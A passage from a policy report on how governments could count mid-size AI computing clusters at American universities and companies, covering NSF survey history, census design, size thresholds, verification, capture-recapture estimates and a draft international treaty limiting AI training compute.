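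The lack of interest is weaker evidence against a new count than it may seem. In 2014 no government regulated AI models by training compute, and the reviewers were considering whether the data helped NSF plan its programmes or universities plan their computing. They had no reason to consider whether it would help a regulator identify which universities could train a model of a given size. The universities' silence doesn't show much either, since few would object to less paperwork.

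The missing laboratory machines are a more lasting problem, because the form would still leave out many of them even if a regulator were eager to use the results.

### Why the floor-space survey lasted

NSF still surveys research space. The 2023 round covered 602 universities, and 26 of them (4.3%) did not respond. The same kind of coordinator gathers answers from offices across each university, and the survey still covers every university that spends more than $1 million a year on research. Both surveys had high response rates, so something else must explain why one continued and the other did not.

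One difference between measuring research space and measuring computing capacity is the unit. NSF measures space in square feet, from the inside faces of the walls. A square foot of laboratory in 2011 is comparable with one in 2023, but a teraflop/s that required several servers in 2007 is now a small fraction of one chip's capacity. Research space also changes slowly. It grew by 3.5% between 2009 and 2011, while median computing capacity grew by 75%.

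Late results are more acceptable for floor space because it grows slowly. NSF published its 2023 floor-space figures in December 2024, a delay about as long as the one for the computing data. But universities told NSF that they saw no benefit in more frequent surveys, because construction and renovation take so long.

Many universities had also built central databases of their space, including the area used for research, because of federal rules on what they may charge to research grants. These universities had done much of the work before NSF's form arrived. Their equipment registers would be less help in counting AI chips.

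The floor-space form still takes substantial work. Universities spent an average of 19 hours completing it in 2013, with a range of 1 to 225. NSF estimated the average cost of staff time for the 2015 round at $684 per university, or about $400,000 in total. NSF's own costs were $1.74 million over two years, mostly for the contractor. Its filing has no equivalent figures for the computing questions, although the 2013 form included a question about how long they took to answer.

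When a university does not answer, NSF uses a statistical model to estimate its floor space from its research spending, whether it is public or private, whether it has a medical school and how much space it reported before. This works because universities that do more research generally need more laboratories. The same method would have worked badly for central computing, since 21 of the 100 universities that spent the most on research had none to report.

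Users of the floor-space data include members of Congress, state legislatures and construction companies that want to forecast demand. The computing data had no comparable regular users to defend them. Part 2 also had less legal protection. The 1985 law requires NSF to document universities' needs for laboratories, including "major research equipment", but it does not mention computing capacity. NSF had added the computing questions on its own initiative and could remove them without going back to Congress.

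Confidentiality may matter more in a future count, especially if an enforcement agency could read the answers. NSF publishes answers about the condition of research space and the area used for research animals only as national totals. It feared that universities would otherwise exaggerate the condition of their buildings to attract staff and grants, or decline to answer about animals. It considered computing capacity harmless enough to publish under each institution's name, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics has released data on individual institutions going back to 2003.

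### Other ways of counting

Some governments have counted research computing to inform a particular decision, not as a regular survey. In Britain, the independent Future of Compute review reported in March 2023 that researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 high-end Nvidia GPUs. This figure is closer to what an AI regulator needs than anything in NSF's data, because it is a count of AI chips. But the review was meant to advise the government on investment, and its figure was made obsolete by one large purchase, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which now has 5,448 chips.

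China's industry ministry publishes national totals that cover a much wider range of machines. It put the country's computing capacity at 230 exaflop/s at the end of 2023, including 70 exaflop/s for AI. These totals combine the capacity of companies, cloud providers and public centres, so they cannot show how much belongs to universities.

Market-research firms such as Hyperion Research and Intersect360 Research survey organisations that run high-performance computers, including companies that a university census would leave out. They sell the results mainly to hardware suppliers, who want to know what customers plan to buy. The surveys cover only sites that agree to take part, so they are better suited to estimating market trends than to listing every cluster.

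Germany collects information about university computers when universities apply for funding. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, reviews applications for expensive equipment, including computers, and can pay up to half the cost. Universities have a strong incentive to describe a proposed machine accurately and in detail because reviewers decide whether it is worth buying. But the applications record planned purchases, so the DFG would still need to ask what each university installed and when it switched the machine off. A cluster that a university or professor bought with other money might not appear in the applications.

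## Is a census of mid-size clusters feasible, and how would it work?

A census of AI chips at American research universities is feasible. The government has a current list of the institutions, almost all of them answer similar surveys, and the census would take roughly as long as the survey of research space they already complete. Companies are much harder to count, because nobody has a list of those that own AI chips.

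The right design depends on whether an agency wants statistics or verification. A statistical count produces totals and works best when respondents have little reason to lie. A census is only a starting point for verification, for example under a treaty that limits AI training, because the agency also has to find owners who don't answer.

### What to count

Chips are the best measure of capacity, but an official who wants to know how large an AI model someone could train also needs to know which chips are in the same cluster. The most useful form would go to each institution and have one row per cluster, with its address, operator and the number of each chip model. The agency could then calculate H100-equivalents itself. If it asked for each cluster's speed instead, the figures would be as hard to compare as Purdue's and Stanford's.

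A census should define a cluster as any group of AI chips that one job can use over a fast network, whoever manages them. NSF missed much of the hardware at leading universities because it asked only about centrally run systems.

A stricter definition appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same jobs. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a cluster, apparently even if three professors owned them and had never connected them. This definition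 makes sense for inspectors, who have to consider what someone could connect later, but it would give a statistics agency a misleading picture of the machines researchers actually use.

Each cluster also needs exactly one respondent. Stanford paid for Marlowe, but the machine is at SLAC, a federal laboratory, so both institutions might report it, or neither. The National Science Foundation's survey of research space excludes federally funded research centres such as SLAC. A Stanford coordinator who applied that rule when counting chips would leave out Marlowe, the university's best-known cluster. The simplest solution is to make the operator responsible for reporting and to record the owner and the host in separate columns.

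### The lower size limit

Fourteen American academic clusters with published chip counts, from Harvard's Kempner cluster down to Purdue's Anvil, have about 3,400 H100-equivalents between them. The table shows how many of them a census would include at different limits.

| Lower limit, in H100-equivalents | Clusters included | Share of the 14 clusters' capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 100% |
| 60 | 9 | 95% |
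| 200 | 5 | 80% |
| 500 | 2 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

A minimum size of 60 H100-equivalents would exclude five of the 14 clusters but only 5% of the capacity. The actual shares excluded would probably be larger, because universities are less likely to publicise small clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones. If, for example, the number of clusters above a given size doubled whenever that size halved, the same minimum would exclude 74% of clusters between 16 and 2,000 H100-equivalents and 27% of their capacity.

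The agency could count most of that capacity by adding one question. Universities would describe each cluster above 60 H100-equivalents in detail and give one combined total for everything smaller, broken down by chip model.

The size limit mainly changes how many universities fill in the detailed part of the form. In 2011, 36% of the universities that answered NSF had a qualifying central system. The limit has little effect on how many universities the agency has to contact, since even those without a cluster have to check before they can answer "none".

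### Whom to ask

For universities, a census can start from the list of institutions in NSF's annual survey of research spending. According to a Federal Register notice, NSF expected to contact about 600 institutions for the 2025 round of its survey of research space. The list excludes military institutions and federally funded research centres, so the agency would have to add them separately. There are only about 40 such centres, and the government publishes their names.

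No equivalent list exists for companies. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) describes an attempt to include data centres in the agency's survey of commercial buildings. EIA chose 50 from CoStar, a commercial property database, and only 26% responded. EIA concluded that it would need a high-quality list of data centres to sample from and the industry's cooperation to publish reliable figures.

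A list of buildings is a poor guide to company clusters because a drug company, for example, may keep its chips in rented space in a data centre, where the landlord knows how much power they use but not what they are. A list of companies has different problems, because a cluster may belong to a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, and head office may not know about the cluster.

The Texas audit of data centres had a better list of whom to survey because any large project has to apply for a grid connection. The pause on connections also gave developers a reason to answer. They had not answered earlier state surveys about water use, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). A company with 200 H100s needs no special connection, so it would not appear on a list like this.

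The agency could survey a sample of companies instead of all of them. It would include every company known to have a large cluster and a random selection of others that do research. Clusters are rare, so the estimate would be imprecise. If one company in 500 had a mid-size cluster, a random sample of 5,000 would find about ten, but chance could easily make that as few as four or as many as 17. The agency could improve the estimate by sampling more companies in fields such as drugs, energy and finance, but it would still get only a rough total and no complete list.

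### What to ask, and how often

A short form could cover most of what an AI regulator or a statistics agency needs.

| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of chips of each model | calculating H100-equivalents |
| Speed of the network between servers | judging whether the chips could train one model together |
| Owner, operator and types of outside user | avoiding double counting and showing who has access |
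| Installation date and planned retirement | updating the list between surveys |
| Chip-hours used by the largest project in the past year | finding projects near a compute threshold |
| Chip-hours rented from cloud companies | measuring access separately from ownership |

Most scheduling programs already record the chip-hours each project uses. At 40% utilisation, an H100 takes about 70,000 hours to perform 10²³ FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. If a university's largest project used 20,000 H100-hours, a regulator could rule out a 10²³ FLOP training run there without asking what the project was about. For projects spread over several universities, the regulator would also have to ask about partners.

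The rental question would also improve on earlier surveys. In its 2013 form, the National Science Foundation asked universities whether they had rented computing from a cloud company and whether their central IT department had arranged the rental, but not how much they had rented.

Academics could reasonably object to having to report each model's purpose or training data. A government might use the answers to discourage research it disliked, and researchers who feared this might avoid sensitive subjects. The objection is much weaker for a form limited to hardware and hours. Universities already report the floor area of their laboratories by scientific field, and many publish more about their clusters than this form would require.

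The agency should run the survey every year, because AI hardware changes quickly. If clusters stay in service for five years on average, about a fifth of them leave the list each year. NSF used to take 16 months to publish its computing data, and after a delay that long, more than a quarter of the entries could be out of date. The agency could send each university its previous answers and ask only for changes. It could also ask operators for a short notice whenever they install or retire a cluster above the limit, which would keep the list useful between surveys.

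### Confidentiality and security

A complete national list would be more useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service than scattered university web pages, because it would show in one place where the chips are and which sites have the most.

The agency can reduce this risk by storing street addresses separately from chip counts and publishing only totals by state and size band. It would also have to withhold some totals, because if only one university in a state has a cluster above 500 H100-equivalents, the state's total for that band reveals the cluster's size. Universities could choose to be listed by name.

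KEDT reports that Texas let data-centre developers either publish all their answers or keep them all confidential. That is simple to run, but it may be part of the reason so few agreed to publish. Letting universities release chip counts without addresses would be more sensible.

Confidentiality would encourage honest answers, but an AI regulator would see only the totals, as with EIA's proposed survey. One solution is to collect confidential statistics from all clusters and, separately, require a named declaration only from those above a higher limit. Universities would need to know which form they were filling in.

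### Hours of work for 600 universities

The best available guide to the burden is the National Science Foundation's *FY 2023 Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities*, which estimates that its questions about research space typically take 19 hours to answer. For 600 universities that would be:

600 × 19 = 11,400 hours

That is about a year of work for six full-time employees. It would cost about $410,000 at the roughly $36 an hour implied by NSF's 2015 estimate of staff costs, or about $860,000 at an assumed $75 an hour for 2026.

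A census of chips might divide the work quite differently. Suppose that 390 universities have no cluster above the limit and need two hours each to confirm it, while 210 spend 19 hours each on the detailed form. The total would be 4,770 hours. If the 100 universities with the highest research spending each spent another 80 hours searching for laboratory-owned machines, the total would rise to about 12,800 hours, with almost two thirds spent on that search. All of these hours are assumptions that the agency would need to test in a pilot. Each participant in EIA's 2026 pilots received only some of the questions, which is a good way to test a long form without overloading anyone.

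The extra search is worth paying for, because the missing laboratory machines were the biggest problem with NSF's earlier count. A coordinator could shorten it by starting with the university's asset register. At about $30,000 per chip, an eight-chip server costs at least $240,000. A university has few single items that expensive, so someone could check all computing purchases above $100,000 by hand. This would miss servers that professors built from gaming cards, but those add little capacity.

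### Checking the answers

Most wrong answers to a census would probably be honest mistakes. The National Science Foundation considers universities' estimates the most likely source of error in its survey of research space. The survey's web form warns respondents when their figures do not add up, and staff compare each answer with the previous round and contact the university about anything odd.

Staff could also check reported chip counts against a machine room's power capacity. A cluster of 500 H100s needs about 710 kilowatts for its servers, so a university that reports one in a 200-kilowatt room has made a mistake. Staff could compare answers with user guides, Top500 entries and invoices. The Texas survey ends with a signed statement that the answers are accurate, which makes lying riskier.

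Random visits would show how reliable the answers were overall. If 10% of universities had left out a significant cluster, visits to 30 universities chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The same 30 visits would be almost useless for verification. If one of 600 universities had a hidden cluster, the chance of visiting it would be 30 in 600, or 5%. If the cluster were in a warehouse that belonged to no institution on the list, the chance would be zero.

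How to handle owners who ignore the survey also depends on its purpose. Universities have answered NSF's voluntary surveys at rates above 95%, so a few reminders are probably enough for them. Owners with something to hide need a stronger incentive. In Texas, projects that did not respond risked being reported to the utility regulator and the governor's office. H.R. 9183, the bill in Congress on data-centre reporting, would allow a fine if an operator's report was more than six months late, although it doesn't set an amount, according to Broadband Breakfast.

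### Estimating what the lists miss

Even without a census, researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many clusters exist. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that the first list has *n*₁ clusters, the second has *n*₂, and *m* clusters appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the first list's share of all clusters:

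*m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*

Rearranging gives the total number of clusters, *N*:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

As an illustration, suppose that one list has 60 clusters, another has 45, and 18 are on both:

*N* = 60 × 45 ÷ 18 = 150

The two lists name 87 different clusters (60 + 45 − 18), so the estimate implies that both missed another 63. From chance error alone, the true total could easily be anywhere between about 105 and 190, by the usual formula.

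Matching mistakes would also skew the estimate. If an analyst missed three of the shared clusters because their names differed between the two lists, *m* would fall to 15 and the estimate would rise to 180. The confusion over who runs MAXIMUS-384 suggests that such mistakes would be common.

The more serious problem is that public lists tend to include the same famous clusters. Suppose a country has 50 famous clusters and 200 obscure ones, and each list contains 80% of the famous clusters and 10% of the obscure ones, chosen independently.

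| | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous clusters | 50 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Obscure clusters | 200 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| All clusters, estimated together | 250 | 60 | 34 | 106 |

Estimating famous and obscure clusters together gives less than half the true number, because the famous ones increase the overlap between the lists and make them look more complete than they are. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer, but an analyst would first have to know which clusters were obscure. Grouping clusters by size and type of owner might partly separate the two.

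Real lists have the same problem. Of the 12 university machines compared earlier, at least five have appeared on the Top500, four are in the State of AI index, and two are confirmed on both. The formula gives 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10, which is fewer than the 12 machines already known. This is only a demonstration, because the sample is tiny and some Top500 entries are unconfirmed. For the five company clusters, the formula errs in the opposite direction. Two are on the Top500 and three are in the index, but none is known to be on both, so *m* is zero and the formula gives no finite total. Energy companies tend to appear on the Top500, while AI-focused buyers tend to appear in the index.

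Lists that copy from each other are not independent. The State of AI index uses the Top500 as a source, and so did Pilz and colleagues. A better pair would be a university census and suppliers' sales records, because suppliers record a sale whether or not the cluster is well known. An analyst could compare the two to estimate how many machines the census had missed, particularly in individual laboratories.

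### Alternatives to a census

Governments could collect similar information in other ways. The table compares the main options for mid-size clusters.

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| University census | nearly all research universities, but only the chips that coordinators find | about 5,000 to 13,000 staff hours per round | low |
| Sales registry | new chips for any buyer; weak on older and resold chips | mostly borne by manufacturers and sellers | medium |
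| Monitoring software | only machines that run it | installation and continuing support | high |
| Condition of research grants | most universities, few companies | low if universities use existing asset registers | medium |
| Energy register | any owner above the power limit | low if added to an existing form | low to medium |

A sales registry would record each chip when the manufacturer or server company sold it. Just a few manufacturers and server companies could supply information about thousands of buyers, including private companies that a university census leaves out. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of past sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They also expect data on academic purchases to be "readily available" to the authorities. That seems optimistic for machines in individual laboratories,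 since a university's asset register may not even list a server's chips.

The registry would become less accurate as owners resold, moved or scrapped their chips. The draft treaty addresses this by requiring 14 days' notice of any transfer and counting broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Applied literally, these rules could require a university to seek approval before returning a faulty GPU for repair. A registry for statistics could use a lighter rule, such as requiring buyers to report each year which chips they still own.

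Monitoring software could keep the list up to date automatically, as it already does for the National Research Platform, whose members joined voluntarily. A government could also require chips to report their location. Scher and colleagues point out that current chips lack the necessary firmware (low-level software built into hardware), and that owners could refuse to install it. They suggest combining the firmware with essential security updates, and think this approach would work better against individuals than against governments, which may be able to defeat the chips' security.

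*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that hardware report how much computation it performs, both to its custodian and directly to an international agency. Such a system could measure training compute, which a yearly form can only estimate. But it would also give an outside body a continuous view of a university's work and give hackers a new route into its machines, which is hard to justify for a statistical count.

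A reporting condition on research grants would cost much less. It should apply to all of a university's AI chips, not just those bought with the grant, since some universities buy clusters with their own money. Almost every institution in NSF's frame receives federal research money, so few could refuse. Universities might reasonably worry that an administration would add further conditions later, or cut off money over a minor error. Congress could limit that risk by setting the questions and the maximum penalty in law.

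An energy register works well for large sites, whoever owns them. The proposed American survey starts at 1 megawatt, and EIA could add a question about AI chips to it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets technical standards for the grid, has proposed rules with a far higher threshold, covering data centres above 50 megawatts, according to 商傳媒. To include a cluster of 60 H100s, an energy register would need a threshold of about 85 kilowatts. Many ordinary server rooms use that much, so most of the forms would come from buildings with few or no AI chips.

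For American universities, the best approach is probably a yearly census that they must answer as a condition of receiving grants, plus a sample of suppliers' sales records to estimate what the census misses. The case for a sales registry is stronger for companies, because the agency has no other way to build a good list of respondents.

### How low should a limit be?

Many researchers who want governments to regulate AI through computing power would leave small and scientific users alone and focus on the few companies that can train the most capable models. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% utilisation would take about 50 years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 500 years to reach California's 10²⁶. On this view, regulating such clusters would impose paperwork on thousands of laboratories without making anyone safer. The American export rule of January 2025 exempted orders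 of up to about 1,700 H100s on similar grounds.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would nevertheless cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that figure. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²², far below any threshold now in law. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A laboratory below the 16-H100 limit could therefore do small experiments freely, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

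The thresholds are this low partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Low thresholds are also meant to prevent people from training a banned model on many small clusters at once. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, and ignoring losses from slow links, it would take about 20 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit were 60 H100s, five or six clusters would be enough.

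With the same safety margin of 20 clusters, someone who worries only about runs above 10²⁵ FLOP can accept a limit of about 160 H100-equivalents, while someone who accepts the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a limit of about 16. Much of the disagreement about limits is therefore about which models are dangerous, and better data on university clusters won't settle that.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is also stricter than it was when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They argued that few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But chips have become faster, and a professor could now cross the limit by buying one server with eight B300s, which has about 18 H100-equivalents. The treaty also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Ten H200s exceed that limit. So do 54 RTX 4090 gaming cards in the same building, although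 their combined computing speed is only about nine H100-equivalents.

All 14 American academic clusters in the earlier table are above the treaty's limit. Their operators would have to declare the location, number, type and, where possible, serial numbers of their chips, and governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, which include all 14, would also have to move into a smaller number of secure facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially onerous, because people already use cloud computers this way, but it would be a bigger change for a university that had just built its own machine room.

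The treaty's rules on training would affect research more directly. Stanford's PSI-32B, at about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, falls in the range that requires monitoring. The laboratory would have to show officials its code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology, but researchers would depend on its judgement. The objection about academic freedom is strong here, though it is weak against a census of hardware. Supporters of the treaty would answer that the risk of human extinction justifies the loss of freedom.

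Enforcement is difficult at this scale. Scher and colleagues used their own judgement, not test results, to rate how useful different methods would be to a government looking for clusters in its own country.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Sales records | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
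| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat useful | – | – |
| Tracking through firmware | – | – | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |

For most mid-size clusters, officials would have to rely on reports from owners and visits by inspectors. Compulsory reporting gets the top rating at every cluster size, but it reveals only the clusters whose owners comply, and inspectors need a reason to visit a particular building. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

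The draft treaty sets inconsistent deadlines for this work. Its main text gives countries 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster, but a schedule in the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Two years seems more realistic, since NSF spent seven months, from October 2023 to April 2024, collecting answers about floor space from universities that had completed the same survey many times before.
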